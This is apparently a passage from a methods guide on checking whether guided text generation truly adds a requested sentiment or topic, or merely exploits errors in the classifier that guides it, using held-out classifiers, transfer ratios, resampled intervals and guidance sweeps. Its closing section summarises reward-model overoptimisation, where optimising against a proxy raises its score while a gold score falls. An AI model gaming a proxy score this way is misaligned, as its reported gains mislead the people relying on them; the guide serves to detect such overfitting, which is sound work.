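*Attribute Alignment* (2021), by Yu, Yu and Sagae, covers cases with and without a second dataset. Their system trains a small network to turn a word such as "positive" or "business" into vectors that GPT-2 attends to as it writes. The network learns by predicting labelled text, so no classifier guides the training. The comparable risk is that the generator learns quirks of its training data and a classifier trained on the same source gives those quirks high scores.

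For sentiment, the training data came from SST, a collection of film-review sentences. Yu, Yu and Sagae trained an external classifier on IMDB reviews and an internal one on a part of SST set aside for development. The external classifier was 88.5% accurate on IMDB's test set. It scored plain GPT-2 at 49.2% and the main version of their system at 64.5%. They report that the internal classifier's predictions were similar but don't give its figures.

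This agreement is evidence against a large effect from quirks found only in SST. It is weaker evidence about sentiment in general, because IMDB, like SST, consists of film reviews, while the prompts included "The potato" and "The lake". The external classifier also had trouble with broken text. It assigned a 96.9% probability of negative sentiment to a PPLM continuation that began "The horse has no need for any of this" and degenerated into punctuation marks. This was the example it scored as most negative out of 30, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, but guided generation could well produce text that exploits them.

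For topics, the researchers used AG News, which has four labels, and DBpedia, which has 14. They found no other datasets with the same topics, so they could not train external classifiers. Instead they trained internal ones on 80% of each development set. On the remaining 20%, these were 89.7% accurate for AG News and 99.3% for DBpedia. The texts were held out, but they had the same source and labelling scheme as the data the generator learned from.

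On AG News, for example, the internal classifier gave 91.6% to GeDi, a rival system trained on the same data, and 64.8% to Attribute Alignment. Human raters put them much closer, at 4.75 and 4.54 on a five-point scale. The classifier may have overrated GeDi, which often inserted words such as "Palestinian" when asked for world news. But selection alone could also have narrowed the gap, because the people rated only the texts chosen as the most relevant from batches of ten, while the classifier scored every text.

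### When the labels don't match

Different label sets are a common obstacle. Lorandi and Belz excluded two topic-control systems from their comparison because the systems' topics didn't map directly to those in the other papers. Excluding systems is reasonable in a comparison, but a researcher testing one specific system needs another solution.

The easiest option is to test only the labels that two datasets share. Many news collections have sections for sport and business, so a classifier for "sport or not sport" could check how well an AG News system controls for sport. "World" is harder to match, since it covers whatever foreign news the other sections leave out. The researcher should then recompute the guide's control accuracy on only the shared topics, so that both classifiers score the same texts for the same labels.

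If no dataset has a usable label, the researcher can write down the guide's definition, label several hundred texts from another source by hand, and use them to train a classifier with different pretraining. Alternatively, the researcher can prompt a language model to apply the written definition and test it on some of the hand-labelled texts. The last resort is to train a different pretrained model on a reserved part of the original dataset. This is better than only changing the seed, but any report should call the resulting classifier internal.

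*FAST* (2022) tested generated text with two evaluation classifiers, only one of which shared training examples with the generator. The first evaluated sentences generated for nine categories of a meta-review, which summarises peer reviews. It was trained on 37,252 labelled sentences, including the generator's whole training set. The second evaluated search advertisements and was trained on a separate set of 5,735 hand-labelled examples. This separation removes the overlap in examples, although the classifier's and generator's training sets may still share a source and a labelling scheme.

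Two classifiers can also use the same label names with different meanings. Suppose a system guided toward positive sentiment writes 600 positive, 250 neutral and 150 negative texts. A two-class guide must label each neutral text positive or negative, and if it labels 200 of them positive, its control accuracy is 80%. A held-out classifier with a neutral class could label every text correctly and give 60%. The 20-point difference comes from the label sets, even if both classifiers label all the positive and negative texts correctly.

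To compare a three-class classifier fairly with a two-class one, the researcher can ignore the neutral probability and check only whether positive scores higher than negative. The three-class figure is still worth reporting, since neutral text doesn't have the requested attribute. When half the requests are for positive text and half for negative, a two-class classifier gives any unguided text about 50% on average, because its two probabilities add up to one. That explains plain GPT-2's 49.2% in the Attribute Alignment experiments. In the PPLM experiments, which used the same prompts and the same size of GPT-2, people judged that only 19.3% of unguided texts had the requested sentiment.

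### Checks before use

Once the labels match, the next step is to check each classifier's accuracy on text that the unguided model generates from the test's prompts. A benchmark score can't replace this check, since the toxicity classifier that Zheng and colleagues tested did far worse on one set of prompts than on another. The check requires labeling a sample by hand and calculating both error rates. With 100 texts that lack the attribute and a false positive rate of 0.1, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. If only 11% of unguided texts have the attribute, 300 texts contain about 33 examples, and the margin for the true positive rate is about 10 points. Adding texts from prompts that often produce the attribute would narrow that second margin. A few garbled texts are also worth including, given the example about the horse.

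The same labelled sample can show whether the two classifiers' errors are correlated. Their overall rate of agreement is misleading, because two accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right. Kim and colleagues measure how often classifiers agree when both are wrong. This works for four topics but not for two labels, where two wrong classifiers always agree. For two labels, q from the formula above is a better measure. Among texts that lack the attribute, the researcher compares B's false positive rate on the texts that A gets wrong with its rate on the texts that A gets right. Similar rates suggest independent errors. If B's rate is 60% on the texts that A gets wrong and 5% on the rest, B offers little protection.

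Estimating q can take more labels than expected. Three hundred texts without the attribute would give only about 30 false positives for a guide with a 10% error rate, and an estimate of q near one half would then be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. Labelling extra texts that A scores highly is an efficient way to find more false positives. However, q describes unguided text and may change under guidance. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation experiments, agreement between reward models fell as reinforcement learning went on, particularly between models from different pretraining runs.

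The last thing to check is what the held-out classifier shares with the generator. The main concern is shared labelled data, because classifiers trained on a dataset may do unusually well on text from a generator that imitates the dataset's style. In the Attribute Alignment experiments, fine-tuned GPT-2 had the highest sentiment score, 78.8%, but a separate classifier gave its texts a 92.2% probability of coming from the training corpus. In some methods, the guiding classifier also shares components with the generator. Kumar and colleagues built their main guiding classifier on GPT-2's word vectors because their method adjusts those vectors directly. A held-out classifier doesn't need GPT-2's vectors and should use its own.

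Shared pretraining between generator and classifier may matter less. Wang and colleagues tested whether a generator can more easily exploit a reward model from its own family, as earlier findings of correlated errors suggested. Reward models scored text from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, relative to other families' reward models. But this advantage existed before any optimisation, and false improvement made up no more of the score increase when the generator and reward model shared a family. The amount of data used to train the reward model made a much bigger difference. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the share of the score increase that stronger reference models did not confirm fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000. If the result carries over to attribute classifiers, comparing guided text with the unguided baseline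 would remove most of the family advantage, since it is present in both.

### Reuse and reserves

A classifier is no longer held out once its score affects which system, setting or text the researcher keeps. Choosing a checkpoint, prompt or guidance strength by classifier B's score is like picking the highest-scoring of several texts, except that the candidates are whole systems.

Choosing the setting with the highest score from B inflates that score in two ways. First, some settings score higher by chance. If ten settings all have a control accuracy of 60% and B scores 300 texts from each, the best will appear to reach about 64%. Scoring fresh texts from the chosen setting removes this error. Second, some settings may produce more text that B wrongly counts as successful. Scoring more texts with B doesn't remove this advantage, and only a different classifier can reveal it.

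Yu, Yu and Sagae chose a guidance weight on a separate set of prompts, but they used their evaluation metrics to choose it. They tried only three values, so reusing the metrics probably had a small effect. Kovacs and colleagues similarly chose combinations of translation metrics on a development set and reported results on a test set, but they also had people rate the final translations.

Using a metric to select training data can also bias its scores. Pombal and colleagues used each of three metrics to select 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, and trained a separate model on each selection. Every metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. The bias was weaker than when metrics were used to choose among finished translations, but it still makes a metric a poor judge of which selection was best. In experiments where their reference reward models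 affected training, Wang and colleagues no longer treated those models as neutral and used separate language-model judges for the main result.

A sensible minimum is one classifier for development, two for the final test, and a sample of texts for people to label. The developer can use the first classifier as often as needed. The final two should differ from the guiding classifier and from each other in training data and pretraining, because a low score from one classifier could mean only that it is a poor classifier. If the final results lead to changes in the system, both become development classifiers and the next test needs new ones. A team that expects several rounds should keep at least one more in reserve and not score any outputs with it until the settings are fixed.

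## Running the test and computing the gain

The test compares four control accuracies. The guiding classifier and the held-out classifier each score both the guided text and the unguided baseline. The test needs the baseline scores because classifiers can differ by 30 points even on unguided text, as they did in the experiments on ScoPE, an editor that Yu and colleagues train to rewrite a language model's output block by block.

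### Prompts and generation

The researcher first chooses a set of prompts and uses it for every system. Some prompts should lead away from the target attribute, because otherwise the model may produce it without guidance. To test ScoPE, Yu and colleagues took the first 32 tokens of five-star and one-star Amazon reviews and had each system write the next 128 tokens. After five-star openings, the guiding classifier labelled 88.9% of the text from unguided GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2) as positive. Guiding the model toward positive text could therefore raise that figure by at most about 11 percentage points. After one-star openings, the figure was 35.6%, so it could rise by about 64 points. Results should be reported separately for each kind of opening, because an average would hide this difference.

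The next step is to generate text from every prompt twice, once with guidance on and once with it off. The model, text length, sampling temperature and any other filtering should be the same in both runs. For a method that reweights tokens, "off" means an exponent of zero. For a method that picks the best of ten candidates, it means picking one of the ten at random.

Some systems have more than one sensible baseline. ScoPE's editor, for example, can be trained with or without a sentiment classifier's score. Comparing the full system with plain GPT-2 XL measures the combined effect of all its parts. Comparing it with an editor trained without the classifier isolates what the classifier added, which makes it the better test for overfitting to that classifier. However, the two editors come from separate training runs, so part of any difference between them could be chance. Yu and colleagues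 list a single training seed, and estimating how large that part is would require training several editors with different seeds.

Both classifiers then label every text from both runs. They should receive the same input, either the continuation alone or the prompt with the continuation. Including a one-star opening would tend to lower the positive-sentiment score, perhaps more for one classifier than the other.

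### The two gains and their ratio

With A as the guiding classifier and B as the held-out one, as before, the calculation is

gain_A = accuracy_A(guided) − accuracy_A(unguided)

gain_B = accuracy_B(guided) − accuracy_B(unguided)

transfer ratio = gain_B / gain_A

If A's control accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and B's from 48% to 68%, the gains are 40 and 20 points, and the ratio of B's gain to A's is 0.5.

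A ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean overfitting. If both classifiers' error rates stay the same, each gain is (TPR − FPR) times the rise in the true control rate, so the ratio is

(TPR_B − FPR_B) / (TPR_A − FPR_A)

however much the text improved. Suppose A has rates of 0.95 and 0.05, and B has rates of 0.85 and 0.15. The ratio without any overfitting would be 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. The hand-labelled sample of unguided text that the researcher used to check the classifiers provides these rates, and so provides the value to compare the ratio with.

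Another way to find that value is to score a second system that targets the same attribute but never used classifier A. If B's gain is half of A's for that system too, a ratio of 0.5 for the system under test is unremarkable. This comparison can mislead if the second system happens to produce text that exploits the same errors in A.

The ratio is misleading when a control accuracy is near 100%. When asked for positive text after positive openings, ScoPE with the classifier's score raised A's control accuracy from 88.9% to 99.0% and B's from 58.1% to 86.2%. These gains of 10 and 28 points give a ratio of 2.8, but A had only 11 points left to gain, while B had 42. A's odds rose about twelvefold and B's about four and a half times, so A's improvement looks larger by that measure. In such cases the researcher should report the four accuracies and base the conclusion on harder prompts. The ratio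 is also unstable when A's gain is close to zero, so the difference between the two gains, which remains stable, is worth reporting as well.

### How many texts the test needs

If each run produces n independent texts, the 95% margin of error on a gain is about

1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

where p₁ and p₀ are the control accuracies with and without guidance. When both are near 50%, 1,000 texts per run give a margin of about 4 points either way, and 100 texts give about 14. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,800 texts. When both accuracies are near 95%, 1,000 texts are enough for that.

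These margins matter most for the claim that guidance had no effect on the held-out classifier's score. Suppose a gain of 10 points would be useful and the observed gain is 3. With 100 texts per run, the interval is −11 to 17, so the guidance may have worked well. With 1,000 texts, it is −1 to 7, which rules out a gain of 10. Neither gain is statistically significant, but only the second result supports a claim of "no useful gain".

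The formula assumes independent texts, and several texts from the same prompt usually aren't independent. In the extreme case where all 20 texts from a prompt always receive the same label, 1,000 texts from 50 prompts carry no more information than 50 texts, for which the formula gives a margin of about 20 points. Using the same prompts in both runs works in the other direction, because it cancels whatever makes a prompt easy or hard with and without guidance. Resampling whole prompts accounts for both effects:

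1. Draw as many prompts as the set contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn prompt, take all of its guided and unguided texts, along with both classifiers' labels.
3. Recompute the two gains, their difference and their ratio.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The labels should stay together because both gains are computed from the same texts. If the set has both positive and negative openings, each kind should be resampled separately. With 1,000 independent texts per run, gains of 40 and 20 points would give a ratio of 0.5, with an interval of very roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

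It is usually better to use more prompts than to generate more texts per prompt. In one experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues used 14 prompts and generated 20 texts per prompt for each sentiment, or 560 texts in total. Resampling only 14 prompts gives an unreliable interval. Generating one text per sentiment from each of 280 prompts would also produce 560 texts, but the interval would be much more reliable.

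### Fluency and diversity

Guidance can raise both classifiers' scores while ruining the text, so the test should also measure fluency and diversity for both runs. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well.

The choice of that language model raises the same problem as the choice of classifier. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared 12-token texts from PPLM, which generates with GPT-2, and Mix and Match, which generates with BERT. Median perplexity under GPT-2 was 113 for PPLM and 264 for Mix and Match, but a fluency score from BERT was better for Mix and Match. People preferred the Mix and Match text 71% of the time at 12 tokens but only 47% at 50 tokens, so neither model's ranking was reliable. A model that neither system uses for generation would give a fairer comparison.

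Repetition also improves perplexity scores. When Yu and colleagues trained ScoPE without its repetition penalty, its output became more repetitive, but its perplexity on camera reviews fell from 11.7 to 10.8. Measuring the share of distinct word pairs and triples in a text would reveal the repetition. In text that ScoPE produced with davinci-002, an OpenAI model, more than 90% of both were distinct.

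A loss of fluency can also reveal how guidance reached a high score. Mireshghallah and colleagues used Mix and Match to rewrite Yelp restaurant reviews with the opposite sentiment. When the energy contained terms for both fluency and sentiment, control accuracy was 99.2% by the guiding classifier and 96.5% by the held-out classifier. With only the sentiment term, the text was close to gibberish, and median perplexity rose from 143 to 3,825. The guiding classifier's figure still hardly changed, at 99.0%, while the held-out classifier's fell to 84.5%.

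### ScoPE: a gain that transferred

The ScoPE experiments used SiEBERT as the guiding classifier. According to Hugging Face's *SiEBERT* page, it is a version of RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model similar to BERT, fine-tuned on 15 datasets of reviews, tweets and other texts. It labels every text either positive or negative. The held-out classifier, which Hartmann describes in *sentiment-roberta-large-english-3-classes*, is also based on RoBERTa-large but has a third class for neutral text. It was trained on 5,304 hand-labelled social media posts and was 86.1% accurate on posts kept out of training.

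The table shows control accuracy as measured by SiEBERT, then by the held-out classifier, with ten editing passes per block. The figures for GPT-2 XL alone come from the 2023 version of the paper. The last column shows the gain in points from adding SiEBERT's score to the editor's training.

| Requested sentiment | Review opening | GPT-2 XL alone | ScoPE without SiEBERT | ScoPE with SiEBERT | Gain from adding SiEBERT |
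|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 88.91 / 58.07 | 95.57 / 77.04 | 99.00 / 86.19 | 3.4 / 9.2 |
| Positive | Negative | 35.55 / 13.57 | 64.29 / 41.04 | 84.55 / 63.63 | 20.3 / 22.6 |
| Negative | Positive | 10.18 / 12.00 | 54.41 / 55.90 | 79.59 / 81.84 | 25.2 / 25.9 |
| Negative | Negative | 65.77 / 64.28 | 88.01 / 87.88 | 95.40 / 94.43 | 7.4 / 6.6 |

The two middle rows are the most informative, because the openings have the opposite sentiment to the one requested and neither classifier's figure is near its maximum. The held-out gain is slightly larger than SiEBERT's in both, with ratios of 1.1 and 1.0. The first row has a ratio of 2.7, but SiEBERT's figure started only 4 points below its maximum. In the last row the gains differ by less than a point, which is too small to interpret. The gains were similar when Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 XL with LLaMA-7B. For positive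 text after negative openings, adding SiEBERT raised SiEBERT's own figure by 21.5 points and the held-out classifier's by 22.9.

Yu and colleagues conclude that ScoPE did not overfit to SiEBERT. The gains are evidence against overfitting to errors specific to SiEBERT's fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against overfitting to errors from pretraining, because both classifiers started from the same network. The classifiers may also share some criteria for what counts as positive, since overlapping groups of researchers built them and SiEBERT's training data included tweets.

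### The case against Mix and Match

In the 2024 revision, Yu and colleagues also scored text from Mix and Match, and this time they inferred that the method had overfitted to SiEBERT. For requests for positive text, its control accuracy was very high when measured with SiEBERT but much lower with the held-out classifier.

| System, asked for positive text | Review opening | SiEBERT | Held-out classifier | Gap in points |
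|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix and Match | Positive | 98.69 | 55.20 | 43 |
| Mix and Match | Negative | 81.41 | 17.66 | 64 |
| ScoPE without SiEBERT | Positive | 95.57 | 77.04 | 19 |
| ScoPE without SiEBERT | Negative | 64.29 | 41.04 | 23 |
| Unguided GPT-2 XL | Positive | 88.91 | 58.07 | 31 |
| Unguided GPT-2 XL | Negative | 35.55 | 13.57 | 22 |
| Unguided davinci-002 | Positive | 86.99 | 51.62 | 35 |
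| Unguided davinci-002 | Negative | 23.01 | 8.09 | 15 |

Much of the gap is unrelated to optimisation. For positive text, DExperts, GeDi and ScoPE without SiEBERT had gaps of between 18 and 31 points. DExperts and GeDi steer generation with small language models trained on text of each class, so they could not exploit SiEBERT. Unguided davinci-002 had a gap of 35 points after positive openings, only 8 points less than Mix and Match.

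The neutral class probably explains these ordinary gaps. Unguided text doesn't depend on which sentiment the researcher requests, so the held-out classifier's figures for the two requests can be combined. After positive openings, that classifier labelled 58.1% of GPT-2 XL's text positive and 12.0% negative, so the remaining 29.9% must have been neutral.

| Unguided GPT-2 XL | SiEBERT: positive | SiEBERT: negative | Held-out: positive | Held-out: neutral | Held-out: negative |
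|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After positive openings | 88.9% | 10.2% | 58.1% | 29.9% | 12.0% |
| After negative openings | 35.6% | 65.8% | 13.6% | 22.2% | 64.3% |

(SiEBERT's figures don't add up to exactly 100%, presumably because they come from separate runs.) In both rows, SiEBERT's positive share almost exactly equals the sum of the held-out classifier's positive and neutral shares. The simplest explanation is that SiEBERT labels nearly all neutral text positive. These totals can't prove that the classifiers agree text by text, but if the explanation is right, the gap should appear when the request is for positive text and disappear when it is for negative text. For DExperts, GeDi and ScoPE without SiEBERT, the gap for negative text was indeed only −1.5 to 4.1 points.

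Mix and Match doesn't fit this pattern. Its gaps for negative text were 36 and 26 points, which SiEBERT's tendency to label neutral text positive can't explain. Its gap for positive text after negative openings was 64 points, more than twice the largest gap among the comparison systems. Something about its output evidently made the classifiers disagree more than usual.

Overfitting is one explanation, and weak wording is another. A search for text that SiEBERT labels negative can stop as soon as the text is slightly negative, and a classifier with a neutral class may label that text neutral. This is plausible because the positive samples that Mireshghallah and colleagues publish include "the country is noted for attracting a quarter-million tourists", which many people would call neutral. If careful readers agreed that such text is neutral, it would lack the requested attribute, and SiEBERT's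 gain would still be partly proxy overfitting. If they found it mildly positive, the two classifiers would differ only in how positive a text must be to get the positive label.

The control accuracies don't separate these cases, but the held-out classifier's full set of labels would help. For positive requests after negative openings, it rejected 82% of Mix and Match's text. If it labeled most of the rejected text neutral, weak wording would be a good explanation. If it labeled most of it negative, the classifiers would disagree about the direction of the sentiment, which is much harder to explain by wording alone.

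The inference has two further problems. First, the appendix doesn't name the classifier that guided Mix and Match. The argument implies that it was SiEBERT, but Mireshghallah and colleagues originally used a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. If Yu and colleagues kept that model, SiEBERT was also a held-out classifier, and its 98.69% would be evidence that the guidance transferred. Second, Mix and Match has no baseline, so its gains can't be computed. It generates text with BERT, and the results for GPT-2 XL and davinci-002 don't show what it would have written without guidance. Overfitting remains a reasonable suspicion, mainly because of the results for negative text, but these figures don't establish it.

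### Mix and Match on its own classifiers

Mireshghallah and colleagues' results avoid some of these problems, because the paper names both classifiers and neither has a neutral class. For sentiment, they checked their Yelp-trained guide against a public BERT model that was also fine-tuned on Yelp reviews. This is a weak check, because one might expect the two to agree about almost everything.

The gains differed between the guide and the held-out classifier when Mix and Match continued short prompts such as "the potato". For texts of 12, 20 and 50 tokens, control accuracy was 94.3%, 96.3% and 93.8% under the guide, and 65.1%, 65.9% and 68.6% under the held-out classifier. Requests were split evenly between positive and negative text, so the unguided baseline is 50% for both two-class classifiers. Averaged over the three lengths, the gain is 44.8 points under the guide and 16.5 under the held-out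 classifier, a held-out-to-guide ratio of 0.37.

That is not strong evidence of overfitting, because the held-out classifier's gain was about the same fraction of the Mix and Match guide's gain on text from PPLM, which used a different classifier for guidance. The Mix and Match guide scored PPLM's text at 71.7%, 74.5% and 73.6%, and the held-out classifier scored it at 58.0%, 57.6% and 60.7%. The average gains are 23.3 and 8.8 points, a ratio of 0.38.

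Even if all the texts were independent, PPLM's ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5. PPLM might also exploit cue words that the Mix and Match guide responds to, in which case both ratios would reflect a kind of overfitting. But the 28-point gap between Mix and Match's average scores isn't good evidence that its search exploited errors specific to its guide. The classifiers may respond very differently to short sentences about potatoes, which are unlike the reviews they were trained on.

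The results for rewriting Yelp reviews support this explanation. When a heavy penalty for changing words left the 1,000 test sentences practically untouched, the guide assigned 4.3% of them to the opposite sentiment and the held-out classifier 5.0%. Both were therefore about 95% accurate on the original reviews. Using those untouched sentences as the baseline gives the following ratios:

| Rewriting method | Guiding classifier | Held-out classifier | Transfer ratio |
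|---|---|---|---|
| Mix and Match, lighter penalty for changes | 97.5% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Mix and Match, heavier penalty for changes | 94.7% | 82.9% | 0.86 |
| Two earlier rewriting systems | 84.9% each | 79.8% and 80.2% | 0.93 each |
| Human rewriters | 83.7% | 85.6% | 1.02 |

On text similar to the classifiers' training data, most of the gain transferred to the held-out classifier. Mix and Match's ratios are a little lower than those of the two earlier systems, which were not optimised against this guide. This suggests some overfitting, especially when the search had to change the classifier's label while altering few words. Any overfitting is far smaller than the raw gap for prompted text implies.

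A third experiment provides clearer evidence because Mireshghallah and colleagues swapped the guide and the held-out scorer. The task was to change how much agency a sentence gives its subject, for example by replacing "wish" with "pursue". One scorer was a trained classifier, and the other checked the sentence's verbs against a word list. Before any changes, 7.5% of 549 sentences had the requested level of agency according to the classifier, and 9.8% did according to the word list.

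When the classifier guided the rewriting, its figure rose to 96.5% but the word list's rose only to 69.0%, for a ratio of 0.66. When the word list was the guide, its own figure rose to 86.0% while the classifier's reached only 23.1%, for a ratio of 0.21. PowerTransformer, an earlier rewriting system, did not search for high scores on either measure. Without a setting that favors words from the list, it reached 64.8% on the classifier and 69.2% on the word list, so the two gains were almost equal. The scorers agreed about its sentences and disagreed when either one guided the search. (Using both as guides brought both figures to about 90%, but left no independent scorer to check the result.)

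### Interpreting the result

The four possible outcomes have different explanations. A gain is "present" if its interval excludes zero and "absent" if its interval excludes any gain large enough to be useful. If neither is true, more prompts are needed. When both gains are present but the ratio is well below the value expected from the classifiers' error rates, the explanations in the first two rows may both apply, and human labels are the best way to tell them apart.

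| Guiding classifier's gain | Held-out classifier's gain | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The attribute probably became more common. The classifiers may still share errors, particularly if they share data or pretraining. |
| Present | Absent | Proxy overfitting is likely if the held-out classifier is accurate on this kind of text and uses the same label definitions. Otherwise it may have missed a real improvement. |
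| Absent | Present | The guiding classifier may have been near 100% already. If it wasn't, the held-out classifier may be reacting to a side effect such as a change in length or style. |
| Absent | Absent | The guidance was too weak or didn't run properly, or the unguided text already had the attribute. The test provides no information about overfitting. |

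## How the two scores change as guidance gets stronger

The same pair of gains at one guidance strength can come from very different curves. Suppose a classifier weight of 5 raises the guiding classifier's score by 40 points and the held-out classifier's score by 20. If a weight of 2 raised them by 20 and 10, the extra guidance was worthwhile, because both gains doubled. If a weight of 2 raised them by 25 and 24, the extra guidance added 15 points to the guiding classifier's score but lowered the held-out score by 4.

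If weak guidance mainly favors texts that really have the attribute, and strong guidance mainly favors texts that the guide wrongly scores highly, both scores should rise at first. As guidance gets stronger, the held-out score should then flatten or fall while the guide's score keeps rising. The held-out score may not rise at first, however, because even weak guidance can do harm if the guide overrates text that the model already writes often.

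### Running and plotting a sweep

A sweep repeats the test at several guidance strengths, using the same prompts each time. One setting is zero, and the others can double from one to the next (1, 2, 4, 8). The plot shows each classifier's gain as a curve, with intervals from resampling prompts, and a second panel can show fluency and diversity. To decide whether the held-out score really fell between two settings, the researcher should resample the difference in scores, because both settings use the same prompts.

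Distance from the unguided model is a better horizontal axis than the weight, since doubling a weight may change the text a lot or hardly at all. The usual measure is the KL divergence of the guided distribution from the unguided one:

KL ≈ average over guided texts of Σ_i [log p_guided(x_i | x_before) − log p_unguided(x_i | x_before)]

A method that reweights next-token probabilities already computes both terms. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens also adds to the distance, so it should be done the same way at every guidance strength. For picking the best of n candidates, the earlier formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives a distance of about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

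KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of the independent score against the score being optimised. That plot also works for methods such as Mix and Match, which give no usable probability for a finished text. Since the guide's control accuracy can't exceed 100%, its average log odds are a better axis when guidance is strong.

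For best-of-n selection, one batch of N candidates per prompt is enough to plot the whole curve up to n = N. The researcher ranks the candidates by the guide's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If n of them are drawn at random, the candidate with rank i has the highest score of those drawn with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the held-out classifier's labels with these probabilities as weights gives the expected held-out score for each n. With N = 4 and n = 2, for example, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

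### Sweeps in controlled generation

Sitdikov and colleagues varied α, the exponent that sets guidance strength in CAIF, and used separate classifiers for guidance and scoring. For toxicity, a BERT model guided the text and a RoBERTa model built to detect offensive tweets scored it. For sentiment, where α ran from −1 to as far as −40, a tweet classifier guided the text and a model fine-tuned on SST-2 scored it. Stronger guidance reduced toxicity as measured by the RoBERTa scorer. In the main comparison, with α = −5, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 43.1% to 3.3%.

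They plotted these results against perplexity, which doesn't measure how far guidance moved the text from what GPT-2 would write. CAIF's text had moved away, yet its perplexity was 15.0, lower than plain GPT-2's 25.5. Some of that drop probably comes from the sampling rule, because CAIF chose among the 20 most likely tokens and plain GPT-2 didn't. With the same rule, DExperts' perplexity fell from 32.4 to 20.2.

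Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2024) published the clearest sweep of guidance strength in *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*. In their system, DGLM, a diffusion model generates an embedding, a vector that summarises the meaning of the continuation. A conventional language model then writes text to match it. At each diffusion step, a linear classifier pushes the embedding towards the requested attribute. The researchers trained this classifier on Amazon reviews and SST-2, and scored the text with SiEBERT, which was pretrained differently but also trained partly on reviews.

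The table shows SiEBERT's control accuracy for 25 continuations of each of 5,000 neutral prompts. The last two columns cover positive and negative requests, respectively.

| Guidance weight | Positive requests | Negative requests | Perplexity | Distinct word triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | 30.6% | 35.6 / 35.6 | 0.868 / 0.868 |
| 5 | 92.7% | 70.3% | 33.2 / 34.6 | 0.870 / 0.867 |
| 10 | 95.9% | 82.4% | 31.1 / 33.6 | 0.869 / 0.866 |
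| 20 | 96.5% | 88.8% | 29.1 / 33.3 | 0.864 / 0.861 |
| 50 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 27.2 / 33.4 | 0.844 / 0.852 |
| 100 | 98.0% | 95.2% | 24.3 / 32.8 | 0.821 / 0.847 |
| 500 | 98.9% | 94.7% | 25.0 / 27.0 | 0.806 / 0.842 |

The held-out score flattens as guidance gets stronger, but never falls by enough to matter. Much of the flattening happens because the score can't exceed 100%, which isn't evidence of overfitting. Above a weight of 20, stronger guidance mostly reduces diversity while adding a few points of control. Lovelace and colleagues don't report the guide's own score, so their sweep shows that the guidance transferred to the held-out classifier, but not whether the guide's score exaggerated the improvement. Sitdikov and colleagues don't report the guide's score either.

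DGLM may also be harder to exploit than other methods. The guide scores the embedding, and a separate model generates the words, so a search can't simply insert a cue word to raise the guide's score.

Lovelace and colleagues used Perspective to score toxicity. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 21.8% without guidance to 0.5% at a weight of 20, while perplexity rose from 28.8 to 38.2. Because Perspective changes over time, they also rescored the published outputs of rival systems with the current version. For the same reason, all settings in a sweep that relies on an online classifier need to be scored at about the same time.

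More recent work reports similar results. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) guides a related system with a small neural network trained on the same two sentiment datasets. Strong guidance brought the share of positive text close to zero, with lower perplexity than GPT-2 Large. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) studies diffusion language models on three tasks and predicts that no single fixed guidance schedule will suit them all. If that is right, each attribute needs its own guidance sweep.

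### Reward models and a gold standard

The best measurements of a falling independent score come from reward models, which predict which answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better answer in each pair, because collecting enough labels from people would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

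Gold scores rose, peaked and fell as optimisation continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two formulas, both with natural logarithms:

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 candidates, then found that it also fit data up to n = 60,000.

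As an illustration, take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, and suppose the proxy's score is 1.2d. (Real proxy scores were only roughly linear in d.)

| Candidates, n | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
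| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 candidates. Choosing the best of 10,000 gives a slightly lower gold score than choosing the best of 10, although the proxy score is more than twice as high. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL of 7.4, where the gold score is 1.36.

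The fall is informative because random noise can't explain it. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then

expected true gain = proxy gain · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of the proxy's gain is real at every strength, and the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the fall to answers unlike the proxy's training data, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. By the same reasoning, a held-out gain that stays at a constant fraction of the guide's could come from noise or a less accurate held-out classifier. A clear fall in the held-out score suggests that the search has found text on which the guide is systematically wrong.

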